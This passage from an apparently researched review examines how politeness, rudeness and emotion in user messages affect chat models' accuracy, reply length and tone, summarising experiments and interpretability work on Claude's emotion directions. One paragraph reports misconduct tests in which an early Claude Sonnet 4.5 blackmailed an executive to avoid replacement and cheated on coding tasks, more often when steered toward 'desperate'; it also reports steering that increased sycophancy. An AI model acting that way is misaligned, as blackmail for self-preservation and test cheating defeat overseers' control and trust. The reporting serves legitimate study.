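Even the effect of the history may partly come from how the replies were scored. One of the eight scores measures how similar a reply is to the user's earlier messages. A civil explanation will probably resemble polite questions more than insults, so this score could fall after a rude conversation even if the replies were identical. Mehta and colleagues report that rude histories mainly lowered this score and the one for grammar. Averaged over the five models, English replies scored 0.594 after a rude history, almost the same as the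 0.595 with no history.

### Are newer and larger models steadier?

GPT-4 handled the rudest prompts better than GPT-3.5 did in the 2024 tests, which suggests that stronger models may be less sensitive to tone. Dobariya and Kumar also speculate that more advanced models may be able to disregard tone and concentrate on the question. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o in their preliminary tests, but they don't give o3's scores for each tone.

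A high score can make a model seem less sensitive to tone than it is. If a model gets 49 of 50 questions right when the wording is neutral, a polite or rude prefix can correct only one answer. To find out whether such a model ignores tone, researchers would need to test it on questions that it gets wrong fairly often.

Of the three models, Gemini 2.0 Flash is the most likely to be unaffected by tone, but part of its difference from the others may be due to chance. Finding a significant effect in one model but not in another doesn't establish that the two differ. Very rude prompts, compared with neutral ones, lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by about 1.7 points more than Gemini's, which is probably more than chance. The gap between GPT-4o mini and Gemini was about 1.2 points, which chance could explain. The three models differ in size, training data and instruction tuning, so the comparison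 can't show why Gemini was steadier.

The experiments that required a single-letter answer also prevented the models from writing out their reasoning first, which many newer models do. In the problem about Jake's money, a model without that step has to choose a letter straight after reading the prompt, including the insult. A model that can reason first may write that Jake had $15 before spending $5, and that this was half of the original $30. Those steps make the right option much more likely, whatever the prefix was. Reasoning should therefore reduce the effect of tone on such questions, though these experiments can't test this.

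All the accuracy figures in these politeness experiments come from models released by April 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and a difference of one or two points in GPT-4o mini is a poor guide to how the newer models behave.

### Do complaints with swearing get worse results?

The analytics company Searchable studied 8 million messages that people in the United States sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. According to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), the chatbots had resolved 31% of complaints that included swearing by the end of the conversation, compared with 41% of calm, clear corrections. They never fixed the problem in 35% of the cases with swearing and 24% of the calm ones.

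Ten points is much larger than any reliable effect in the experiments, but nobody assigned these users to swear or stay calm. People usually swear at a chatbot because something has already gone wrong. In *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, 葉 (2026) reports that 52% of the hostile messages followed ignored instructions, wrong or invented answers, or misunderstood requests, and another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture from the chatbot. A user is more likely to swear after four failures than after one, and the chatbot is also more likely to fail again.

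A difference in problem difficulty could produce the whole gap. Suppose chatbots fix 50% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, whatever the user's tone. If 70% of calm complaints are about easy problems, chatbots will resolve 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41% of them. If only 37% of complaints with swearing are about easy problems, chatbots will resolve 0.37 × 50% + 0.63 × 20% ≈ 31% of them. These match the reported rates, even though swearing has no effect in the example.

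The two kinds of complaint probably also differ in how much they say about the task. "You left out the March figures" identifies the error, while "wrong again, you idiot" doesn't, and wouldn't even without the insult. If the calm messages were also clearer, as 24 Канал's description suggests, the missing information could account for some of the difference.

Some press coverage nevertheless treats the swearing as the cause. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) says that chatbots have feelings and perform worse when people abuse them. But its practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. It recommends skipping any polite or rude preamble, explaining exactly what was wrong with the answer, and starting a new chat if the conversation isn't making progress.

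An experiment could separate the effect of tone from the difficulty of the problem. A researcher would take real conversations up to the point where the user complains, write a correction that names the mistake, and make two copies of each. One copy would add an insult to the correction, and the other would add a civil sentence of similar length. The same model would then continue each copy many times. Because the copies would differ only in the added sentence, a consistent difference in how often the model fixed the problem would show an effect of tone.

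## Does the wording of a message change the length of the reply?

Tone has a larger effect on how much a model writes than on whether its answer is right. Dobariya and Kumar measured both in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, the 570-question experiment from the introduction. They took ten multiple-choice questions from each of 57 subjects and put before them seven prefixes of 18 to 25 words, ranging from flattery to a threat. Four models answered every version ten times. The models had a system prompt with instructions to reason step by step and finish with an answer letter, so most of each reply was reasoning.

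The table shows average accuracy, followed by the average number of output tokens.

| Prefix | GPT-4o | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 88.6%, 291 | 86.3%, 1,373 | 89.2%, 928 | 86.8%, 1,943 |
| Very polite | 88.5%, 286 | 86.3%, 1,379 | 88.5%, 895 | 86.5%, 1,979 |
| Polite | 88.7%, 277 | 86.2%, 1,366 | 89.0%, 939 | 87.7%, 2,195 |
| Neutral | 87.8%, 270 | 86.4%, 1,216 | 90.1%, 800 | 88.2%, 1,222 |
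| Rude | 89.0%, 223 | 86.8%, 1,199 | 87.6%, 725 | 85.3%, 1,652 |
| Very rude | 88.2%, 261 | 87.0%, 1,278 | 87.7%, 798 | 86.0%, 1,822 |
| Threatening | 88.7%, 261 | 86.9%, 1,234 | 88.6%, 942 | 87.0%, 1,605 |

GPT-4o wrote 17% less after the rude prefix than after the neutral one, and its accuracy was about a point higher. GPT-5 nano wrote almost the same amount after both, but 12% to 14% more after the three courteous prefixes. (The 12% drop from polite to rude wording given in the introduction was GPT-5 nano's, not GPT-4o's.)

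The researchers found that Flash Lite's replies varied most in length, with replies to neutral messages 44.3% shorter than replies to polite ones. No model's accuracy varied by more than three percentage points.

### What else the prefixes asked for

The rude prefix begins "Do not waste my time or give any extra text." In the very rude one, the user asks whether the model is stupid, then demands an answer "without any useless commentary". A model that writes less after these prefixes may just be following the instruction to be brief.

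The neutral prefix has the same problem, because it asks for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option". The flattering and very polite prefixes don't mention length, and the polite one asks the model to evaluate the question carefully. All four models wrote more after each courteous prefix than after the neutral one, but this doesn't show that politeness makes a model wordy, since the request for a single letter may have shortened the neutral replies. None of the models replied with only a letter, presumably because the system prompt still required reasoning.

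Comparing the two rude prefixes gives some evidence that the models were following the instructions rather than reacting to the rudeness. Only the very rude prefix contains an insult, but its instruction is less strict. It forbids only useless commentary, while the rude one forbids "any extra text". All four models wrote 7% to 17% more after the very rude prefix than after the rude one, when they should have written less if rudeness itself shortened replies.

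A demand for a quick answer can also lower accuracy when a model reasons in its reply. Flash Lite answered 25 questions correctly after the neutral prefix but wrongly after the rude one. Its totals imply that the reverse happened on only eight questions. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 200 times.

One of the 25 questions asks for the best angle to fire a cannon from a moving truck so that the ball goes as far as possible. After the rude prefix, Flash Lite wrote a 435-token reply that gave the textbook answer of 45° and dismissed the truck's speed as irrelevant. After the neutral prefix, it wrote 10,358 tokens, worked through the effect of the truck's motion and correctly chose 49°.

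### Why did Flash Lite write more after the rude prefix?

Flash Lite wrote 35% more on average after the rude prefix than after the neutral one. Obedience can't explain this, because both prefixes discourage a long answer and the rude one does so more forcefully. Flash Lite's averages were identical in all ten runs, so the repetition doesn't make the result more reliable.

The run-by-run averages for its larger relative, Gemini 2.5 Flash, suggest a possible explanation. After the very rude prefix, five runs averaged between 726 and 756 tokens and the other five between 842 and 873. Runs with the other prefixes, except the neutral one, fall into similar groups roughly 100 tokens apart. It would be strange for hundreds of replies to all get longer in some runs and not in others.

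A single very long reply is a more likely cause of the difference. The two groups of very rude runs differ by about 118 tokens per reply, or about 67,000 tokens over 570 replies. One reply of that length would account for the gap, and the model may have produced it by repeating itself until it reached a limit.

If Flash Lite sometimes did the same, about four such replies would account for the whole gap between its average reply lengths after rude and neutral prefixes. With identical runs, those replies would recur every time. The researchers published Flash Lite's replies to three questions, and each time the reply to the rude version was much shorter than the reply to the neutral one. They chose those questions because Flash Lite answered the rude version wrong, so the three may not be typical. Median lengths, which a few very long replies hardly affect, would show whether Flash Lite usually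 wrote more after the rude prefix.

### Separating rudeness from requests for brevity

A researcher needs four versions of each message to separate the effect of tone from the effect of instructions. The token counts below are invented, and show what would happen if requests for brevity shortened a model's replies and rudeness had no effect on their length.

| | No request about length | Request for a short answer |
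|---|---|---|
| Civil | "Could you answer this question?" (270 tokens) | "Could you answer this question briefly?" (220 tokens) |
| Rude | "Answer this question, you idiot." (270 tokens) | "Answer this question briefly, you idiot." (220 tokens) |

The effect of rudeness is the difference between the rows, and the effect of the instruction is the difference between the columns. Comparing the top left with the bottom right would suggest that rudeness shortens replies by 50 tokens, when it has no effect on their length. The comparison between GPT-4o's replies to the polite and rude prefixes also changes both tone and instruction at once. The full design would also show whether a request for brevity has more effect when it comes with an insult.

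Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, changed the politeness of real requests without adding anything about length. They had GPT-4 Turbo label opening messages from WildChat as polite or non-polite, then rewrite each one in the other tone, changing as little else as possible. For example, "Write a critique of the Hundred cricket format" became "Could you please write a critique of the Hundred cricket format?" They kept the 15,961 pairs whose versions differed by no more than five tokens and had GPT-4 Turbo answer both messages in each pair.

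Replies to the polite versions averaged 483 tokens and replies to the others 496. After adjusting for prompt length, Alavi and colleagues estimated that politeness shortened replies by 14 tokens, or about 3%. They found no clear difference between types of task. In a smaller test, 401 people rated the quality of replies to 20 of the pairs about the same for both tones.

So without a hidden request for brevity, politeness made replies slightly shorter, the opposite of what the seven-prefix experiment seemed to show. But 79% of the original messages were non-polite, so most of the polite versions were GPT-4 Turbo's rewrites, while most of the non-polite ones were people's own words. If the rewriting also made messages tidier or clearer, that could explain some of the 14-token difference. The researchers excluded pairs with larger changes in length partly because GPT-4 Turbo had corrected the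 grammar in many of them. Most non-polite messages were plain commands, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of insults.

The closest test to the full four-way experiment is *Does Being Rude to AI Work?* (Bennett, 2026), by an employee of Arize, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. Bennett compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models. Rudeness seemed to shorten replies, but much of this effect disappeared once Bennett separated tone from instructions to keep answers short. A company blog post is weaker evidence than a full research paper, but we would expect this result if models were mostly obeying the instructions.

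Explicit requests about length have much larger effects than 3%. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, shortened replies by up to 88% by asking for only the minimal answer. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 422 words on 28 topics with no word limit, 190 with a limit of 200, and 94 with a limit of 100. With a limit of 1,000 it wrote 881, so it seems to have treated the limit partly as a target.

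However, some requests have little effect on length. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), four models summarised texts of 2,000 to 96,000 tokens, and asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one barely changed the summary's length. This may be because models follow a number more easily than an adjective, or because a short instruction has less influence when the text is so long.

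### Does a long message get a long reply?

A model that matched the length of its user's messages would give a long reply to the two-hundred-word message about the kitchen floor, even though the answer is still 408. It is hard to tell from chat logs whether models do this, because people tend to write more when they want more done.

In the data from Alavi and colleagues, replies were about one token longer for each extra token in the prompt. But prompt length and politeness together explained less than 1% of the variation in reply length. Adding the type of task raised this to about 10%. After adjusting for prompt length, replies to writing requests were about 190 tokens longer than replies to classification requests.

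Researchers have tested the effect of prompt length more directly by shortening prompts, usually in the hope of saving money. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, compared six methods of shortening prompts, along with deleting words at random. Most of the methods removed about half the text. On 1,000 questions, the average reply changed as follows:

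| Model | Words after the original prompt | Words after shortened prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.9 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 124.6 | 121.8 |

The length of the replies changed by only about 2%, and two of the three models wrote longer replies. If these models had matched the length of their prompts, their replies should have become much shorter.

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested newer models with a blunter method. A program removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and a few other kinds of word from 11,465 questions, so that "What is the capital of France?" would become "What is capital France?" This shortened the questions by about 15 tokens each. GPT-4o's replies stayed the same length. Those of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 grew by 10, 13 and 18 tokens on average, even though the researchers had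 lowered the maximum reply length for the clipped questions from 400 tokens to 300. Most of GPT-5.4's increase was hidden reasoning, so a user might not have noticed any change.

The clipped questions were often harder to understand, so this is a poor test of length alone. "Ann took five apples from Tom" and "Ann took five apples to Tom" become the same sentence without their prepositions. Sonnet 4.6 was 2.7 times as accurate when given the full question and required to answer tersely as when given the clipped question, so it probably got well under half of the clipped ones right. The models may have written more because the questions were unclear.

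*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) gives more evidence that uncertainty makes models wordier, which it calls "verbosity compensation". In one example, a model had to give the average length of some sentences, and the correct answer was 15.5. The model assigned a 48% probability to starting its answer with "Average" and 18% to starting with "15". It wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words", which is wrong and longer than a bare number.

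*Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026), a randomised trial on a working system, fits this explanation too. Shortening prompts moderately made replies shorter, but shortening them aggressively made replies about 3% longer than those to the full prompts. Replies were especially likely to grow when the shortening cut off references to the context or broke up the structure of the instructions. The researchers suggest that a model can do without some of a prompt's words, but starts covering several possibilities once the request becomes unclear.

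But an unclear request doesn't always get a longer reply. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, analysed 16,447 requests for advice from three collections of chats. In the largest collection, about one request in six was long but gave little useful information. These requests got shorter and vaguer answers than others, including others on similar topics or of similar length. For example, a chat model asked to recommend a laptop may have little to say if the user writes three paragraphs without mentioning a budget or a purpose. The study didn't compare different wordings of the same request, so other differences between the requests could also have affected the answers.

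All the experiments here removed words. To test whether long messages get long replies, a researcher would also need to add some, for example by putting a few sentences about the user's morning before the question about 17 × 24. The results so far make it unlikely that chat models copy message length to any great extent, but padding could have an effect that shortening doesn't.

### Why chat models write long replies by default

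The length of the user's message has little effect, but reply length varies widely between models. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, average replies without a word limit ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3 on the same topics. Differences in instruction tuning are a likely cause, and RLHF in particular can make replies longer.

People tend to prefer the longer of two replies. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of ratings in several languages, found a slight preference for length among both human raters and language models acting as judges. The models chose the longer reply about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer, and people favoured length a little more. This preference may be reasonable, since a longer reply may contain more useful information, but RLHF can turn it into a strong habit of writing long replies.

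A reward model usually learns a score r for each reply, so that:

P(people prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose two replies are equally good except for their length, and people prefer the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model will score the longer reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The chat model is then trained to raise its score, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. If that training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the longer reply by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, a model that began by giving each reply half the time will give the longer one about 98% of the time.

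Real training rarely reaches the optimum, and the value of β is only an example. But the calculation shows how even a weak preference for length among raters can make a chat model wordy. Training directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, can have the same effect. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier research in which direct preference optimization, a common method of this kind, made replies longer.

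Poddar and colleagues measured the wordiness of twelve models' replies to questions that already had reference answers, most of them written by people. On questions from Google searches, the reference answers averaged 27 tokens, GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies averaged 63, and the newer GPT-4o mini's averaged 142. In 500 replies that the researchers marked up by hand, about 42% of the text was the answer itself, 21% was extra information that might help the user, and 18% was irrelevant. The models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much of the extra length came from RLHF.

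Training a model to write shorter replies can also be difficult. Poddar and colleagues trained the small model Phi-3 mini on human answers from two of their collections and expected its replies to get shorter. Instead, they became about 25% longer relative to the reference answers. The researchers suspect that there was too little training to overcome what the model had already learned, or that the training had disrupted the model's ability to end its replies.

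Developers can correct the bias by collecting ratings of length separately from ratings of quality. Under the instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human ratings, people score each reply from 1 (succinct) to 5 (verbose) relative to what the prompt called for, so two replies of the same length can get different scores. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, while a "yes" that restates the question and explains the answer is verbose. Developers can use ratings like these to discourage needless length without discouraging long answers to questions that need them.

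## How chat models respond to anger, sadness and praise

Emotional tone is harder to measure than length. If a user writes that their dog has died and the model replies "I'm so sorry, that must hurt terribly", a program that looks for negative words may score the reply as sad, although most people would call it comforting. Several of the studies below rely on automatic scores with this weakness.

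A kind reply to an angry message may also be nothing more than the model's default style. To check, suppose we score the tone of many messages and replies from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive) and fit a straight line:

reply tone = a + b × message tone

The model is matching if b is positive, compensating if b is negative, and indifferent if b is zero. A cheerful default style raises a, so a model can sound happier than nearly all of its users and still be matching them.

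### Does GPT-4 answer negative questions positively?

In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, Bardol (2025) reports an "emotional rebound" in GPT-4, which usually gives neutral or positive answers to negative questions. Bardol wrote 52 questions in neutral, positive and negative tones and collected one reply to each of the 156 versions. For example, Bardol asks neutrally whether coffee improves concentration, then calls this obvious and invites agreement in the positive version, and writes "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?" in the negative one. GPT-4 rated each of its own replies as positive, negative or neutral.

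The abstract says that negative questions drew negative replies about 14% of the time, neutral ones 58% and positive ones 28%. But these are the shares among all 156 replies, including those to neutral and positive questions. Bardol also gives percentages for each tone, which correspond to these numbers of replies:

| Tone of the question | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
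| Negative, as published | 6 | 28 | 18 |
| Negative, corrected to fit the totals | 14 | 28 | 10 |
| Neutral | 6 | 38 | 8 |
| Positive | 1 | 25 | 26 |

The correction is needed because the published rows add up to 13 negative and 52 positive replies, while Bardol's totals are 21 and 44. Bardol also writes that 14 of the 52 negative questions got negative replies, and with that figure the rows add up to the totals.

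The correction reverses the main result. In the published row, positive replies rise from 8 to 18 when the wording is negative and negative replies stay at 6, which would be compensation. In the corrected row, negative replies rise from 6 to 14 and positive replies hardly change, which is weak matching. In both versions, most negative questions drew a neutral or positive reply (88% as published, 73% as corrected), but so did 88% of the neutral questions.

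The ratings also measure opinion more than emotion. The negative questions are sceptical, not angry or sad, and Bardol asked GPT-4 whether its answer took an "affirmative, negative or neutral position". If GPT-4 tells a sceptic that coffee doesn't help, the answer is negative about coffee but agrees with the user, so GPT-4 could rate it as negative or affirmative.

On sensitive topics such as justice, drugs and politics, GPT-4 matched the tone of the question, and the effect was large. In Bardol's table for these topics, 67% of negative questions drew negative replies, compared with 8% of neutral questions and none of the positive ones. Bardol also says that the effect of tone disappeared on these topics, and suggests that safety training overrides GPT-4's response to tone there. In one example, GPT-4 said that AI can't replace teachers however Bardol phrased the question, but the table doesn't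 show the disappearance that safety training is meant to explain.

### Matching the user from a more cheerful default

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides a much better measurement. 334 people each had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot on topics such as gratitude, guilt and depression. A separate language model scored each side's sentiment from 0 to 10. The fitted line had an intercept (a) of 3.90 and a slope (b) of 0.59.

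By this line, a user who averages 2 gets replies that average about 5.1, and a user who averages 8 gets about 8.6. The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases, but its tone still rose and fell with the user's. This also happened within each of the twelve topics, so the pattern is not only due to people and chatbots both writing cheerfully about topics such as gratitude.

The direction of influence is less clear. Each score covers a whole conversation, and on negative topics users' messages became more positive with each exchange, so some of the similarity may come from users following the chatbot. The chatbot also had a custom system prompt for encouraging dialogue, and participants were describing their own experiences, not attacking the chatbot.

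The effect runs in the same direction in companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) reports slopes between 0.089 and 0.333 relating the emotion scores of users' messages to those of the chatbots' replies. After a user's message scored above 0.5 for an emotion, the chatbot's score for that emotion rose too. The study describes this as amplifying the user's emotions, but a slope below 1 means that the chatbot's score changed less than the user's. Some of the rise in sadness may also be sympathy, which is easily misclassified as sadness in automatic scoring.

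Neither study found a negative slope. Both results are consistent with a model that is warm by default, so its replies to sad messages are warmer than the messages themselves, but that becomes a little less cheerful when the user is unhappy.

### ChatGPT in a parking dispute

A chat model can also return hostility if its role calls for it. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) asked ChatGPT to take part in five real, filmed arguments over parking spaces. They gave it each dispute one turn at a time and compared its responses with what the people said. As the arguments went on, ChatGPT increasingly answered impoliteness with impoliteness. Instead of open insults, it often used implied ones, which include sarcasm such as thanking someone for ruining your day.

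In Tantucci and Culpeper's experiment, ChatGPT was playing a motorist in a quarrel, not helping a user who had insulted it. A perfectly polite motorist would have been a poor imitation. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim in Lancaster University's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". Tantucci and Culpeper cite earlier work in which ChatGPT responded to impolite prompts by being less engaged than usual, without being clearly rude.

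### What praise, anger and blame did to ChatGPT's drafts

In *How Human Is AI?* (2026), Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges asked supervisors in the United States to use GPT-4o to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had caused health complaints. After the first draft, each person asked for improvements twice. The researchers randomly assigned them to praise the model (by saying it should feel proud), express anger, blame it (by saying it should feel ashamed), or stay neutral. Four raters who didn't know which group a conversation came from scored how much the drafts improved, from 1 to 5.

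| Tone of the user's requests | Average improvement | Difference from neutral, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.84 | – |
| Praise | 3.70 | 0.7 |
| Anger | 3.53 | 0.5 |
| Blame | 3.32 | 0.3 (not significant) |

Tone accounted for about 9% of the variation in improvement, a larger effect than the accuracy experiments found for rude prefixes. But these participants wrote their own requests, so someone told to be angry might also have said more about what was wrong with the draft. The researchers controlled for the length of the requests but not for their content. All three emotional groups scored above the neutral one, possibly because people in the neutral group pushed less hard for changes. The comparisons between groups also seem to count each person's two requests as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

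The ratings measure quality, so they don't show whether GPT-4o sounded hurt, pleased or calm. Reply length didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The participants then asked whether the company should warn its customers, which could cost 200 jobs, or stay silent and put the public at risk. GPT-4o put less emphasis on the public interest after anger than after neutral messages (2.65 against 3.36), and less on corporate interests after blame (1.08 against 1.78), but the overall tests narrowly missed significance. The abstract instead says that anger reduced the emphasis on corporate interests and blame increased the emphasis on the public.

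Finally, the participants wrote an email, without AI, to a subordinate who had forgotten a safety test. To catch people who pasted the task into a chatbot, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and excluded the 19 replies that contained it. Emails from people who had blamed GPT-4o scored higher than emails from people who had praised it on negative emotion (2.21 against 1.38), hostility (2.08 against 1.21) and disappointment (2.78 against 1.61). The researchers report significant differences only between these two groups, so we can't tell whether blaming the model made people harsher or praising it made them kinder.

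### Finding emotions in a model's internal activity

Studies of replies can't show whether a model that stays calm missed the user's anger or noticed it and replied calmly anyway. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) investigates this by examining the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that stand for particular emotions. They had Claude write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion, and told it not to name the emotion. They then ran the stories back through Claude and averaged its internal activity for each emotion:

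direction for anger = average over anger stories − average over all emotions

For example, if a model had only two numbers per token, and they averaged (3, 1) for anger stories and (1, 1) for all emotions, the direction for anger would be (2, 0). The researchers also removed patterns common in unemotional text. They could then measure how strongly Claude's activity pointed in the anger direction at any token.

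These directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user says they feel great, Tylenol has taken away all their pain, and they want more. The researchers changed only the dose, so the user sounded equally happy in each version. Just before Claude's reply, activity in the "terrified" direction was much higher at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000.

Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour, but they don't claim that Claude feels anything. They also found no evidence of a lasting mood. The directions mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, so if Claude writes a story about a frightened character, they reflect that character's fear for a while. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) questions the word "functional", because patterns that influence behaviour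 may still not serve the functions that emotions serve in people.

### Keeping the user's emotion separate from the reply's

The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotion from the user's. They measured Claude's activity at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after the label "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The emotions at these two points were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The emotions in the reply correlated more strongly with those at the colon (0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (0.59).

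In all eight cases, activity in the "loving" direction rose between the two points. In one, a user complains that the last response was completely unhelpful, and Claude's reply begins "I appreciate you being direct with me." Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes a sad user who writes "Everything is just terrible right now". The "loving" direction becomes active before the reply and stays active during it.

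This looks like compensation, but some of the warmth is probably Claude's default, since "loving" also rose for the messages about a boring report and about 3,000-year-old honey that is still edible. Claude can also match one emotion while adding another. When a user was wildly excited to talk to an AI, the "happy" direction was active in both the message and the reply, but "calm" was active only in the reply.

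The researchers studied how Claude keeps two speakers' emotions apart by generating dialogues in which the human and the assistant had randomly chosen emotions. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. The two sets were nearly at right angles, so activity in one is almost no help in predicting activity in the other.

As a simplified example, suppose a model uses two numbers to represent anger, the first for the current speaker and the second for the other speaker. During a hostile message from the user, they might be (8, 0). When the assistant's turn begins, they should become (0, 8), because the angry person is now the other speaker. The model still represents the user's anger, which it needs in order to apologise or explain, but the number that would make its own words angry is zero. With only one number, it would have to either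 lose track of the user's anger or carry it into the reply.

Representing the two speakers' emotions separately makes a calm reply possible but doesn't guarantee one. A model playing an angry motorist also needs to keep the speakers apart, and could represent both as equally angry. The researchers found the same two sets of directions when they replaced the human and the assistant with characters called Person 1 and Person 2, so the separation isn't specific to polite assistants and would help any model that predicts dialogue. They also found that the directions for the other speaker seem to reflect how the current speaker might react, and suggest that this could help regulate the emotions in a conversation.

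### Changing Claude's replies by steering

Sofroniew and colleagues used *steering* to test whether a direction affects a reply's tone or is only related to it. Steering means adding a direction to Claude's internal activity, or subtracting it, while Claude writes.

Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" directions made Claude more sycophantic, meaning it was more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding the "angry", "desperate" or "afraid" directions also made it harsher.

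The "loving" and "calm" directions affect what Claude tells users as well as how kindly it says it. In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict disasters. Claude normally disagrees politely and suggests testing the idea by sealing a dated painting. Adding "loving" made it encourage the belief and tell the user to paint with intention, while subtracting "loving" made it disagree more bluntly. Subtracting "calm" made it swear and write "YOU NEED TO GET TO A PSYCHIATRIST RIGHT NOW."

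Steering also changed behaviour in tests of misconduct. In one, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so 22% of the time without steering, 72% when steered toward "desperate", and never when steered toward "calm". In another, Claude could pass coding tasks only by cheating, and steering it toward "desperate" made it cheat more. In some of those cases its writing still sounded composed, so studies that score only the tone of replies would miss an effect like this.

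### What instruction tuning changed in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues also measured the same emotion directions in Claude's pretrained version and compared the two versions just before they replied to neutral and emotionally difficult messages. Instruction tuning had increased activity for quiet emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and reduced it for expressive ones, both pleasant ("playful", "exuberant") and hostile ("spiteful").

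The changes were similar for the two kinds of message (correlation 0.90) but somewhat larger for the difficult ones. In the earlier formula, tuning seems to have mainly changed a, Claude's default, and not b, its response to the user's emotion. Training on ratings from people who prefer composed replies could have this effect. The comparison assumes that each direction means the same thing in both versions, which the researchers think is likely but didn't test directly.

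When a user told Claude that it was wise and basically perfect, the pretrained model replied, "I'm flattered by your kind words, but I don't think I'm perfect." The tuned model said it didn't think the praise was accurate and that such praise "actually makes me a bit uncomfortable". Tuning had reduced activity for "happy" and "jubilant" and increased it for "uneasy" and "troubled".

However, the pretrained model was already fairly modest. In another message, a user says they have stopped talking to most people because only the AI understands them. The "loving" and "empathetic" directions were highly active in both versions. Both replies expressed concern, but the pretrained model first said it was honoured by the user's trust, and tuning made Claude's reply more direct. As with the polite assistant that DeepMind described in Gopher's prompt, a pretrained model can produce a caring reply if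 the text indicates that an assistant speaks next.

### Do other models work the same way?

Researchers have repeated part of this work on models that anyone can download. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied two small instruction-tuned models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) studied the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B.

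Van der Ben and colleagues and Hollowell both tested whether a model's emotion directions are arranged in the way people rate emotions. In Claude, the directions differed mainly in how pleasant the emotions are, and this difference had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.76 in Apertus, 0.83 in Gemma 4 and 0.72 in Gemma 2. Results for the second difference, intensity, were less consistent. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, the best correlation for each model was about twice as high with stories written by Gemma as with those written by Apertus. Hollowell found a correlation close to Claude's, but didn't count it as a replication because it depended on using all 171 emotions and looking late in the network.

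Gemma 2 had no instruction tuning, so a model can evidently learn this arrangement from pretraining alone. But it isn't very surprising that "joyful" ends up near "happy" and far from "miserable". Hollowell found much of the arrangement in the fixed numbers Gemma assigns to each token before using any context. Neither study tested steering or the separation between speakers, which matter more for explaining calm replies.

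Hollowell also tried to repeat Anthropic's test with twelve emotional situations, such as a dog's death, but the strongest direction was for the wrong emotion every time. A second scoring method ranked the right emotion in the top 15 of 171 in all twelve cases, though Hollowell chose it after the first had failed and treats the result only as a clue. The test also measured activity at the end of the user's message, where the signal was weaker in Claude too.

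In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed the emotion directions from two small Qwen models. This made the models worse at judging whether tweets were positive or negative, by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points more than removing random directions did. With film reviews, the extra loss was under one point and not significant. The researchers say the results don't establish a specifically emotional mechanism, because the directions may overlap with more general information about sentiment. The task was also to label text, so the study doesn't show how removing these directions would affect the tone of a reply.

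Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Are My Names* that strong emotion from a user sometimes made Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, drop its usual assistant manner and reply theatrically, as if it were acting in a story. Llama 3.1 8B, another smaller model, could drift the same way over several turns.

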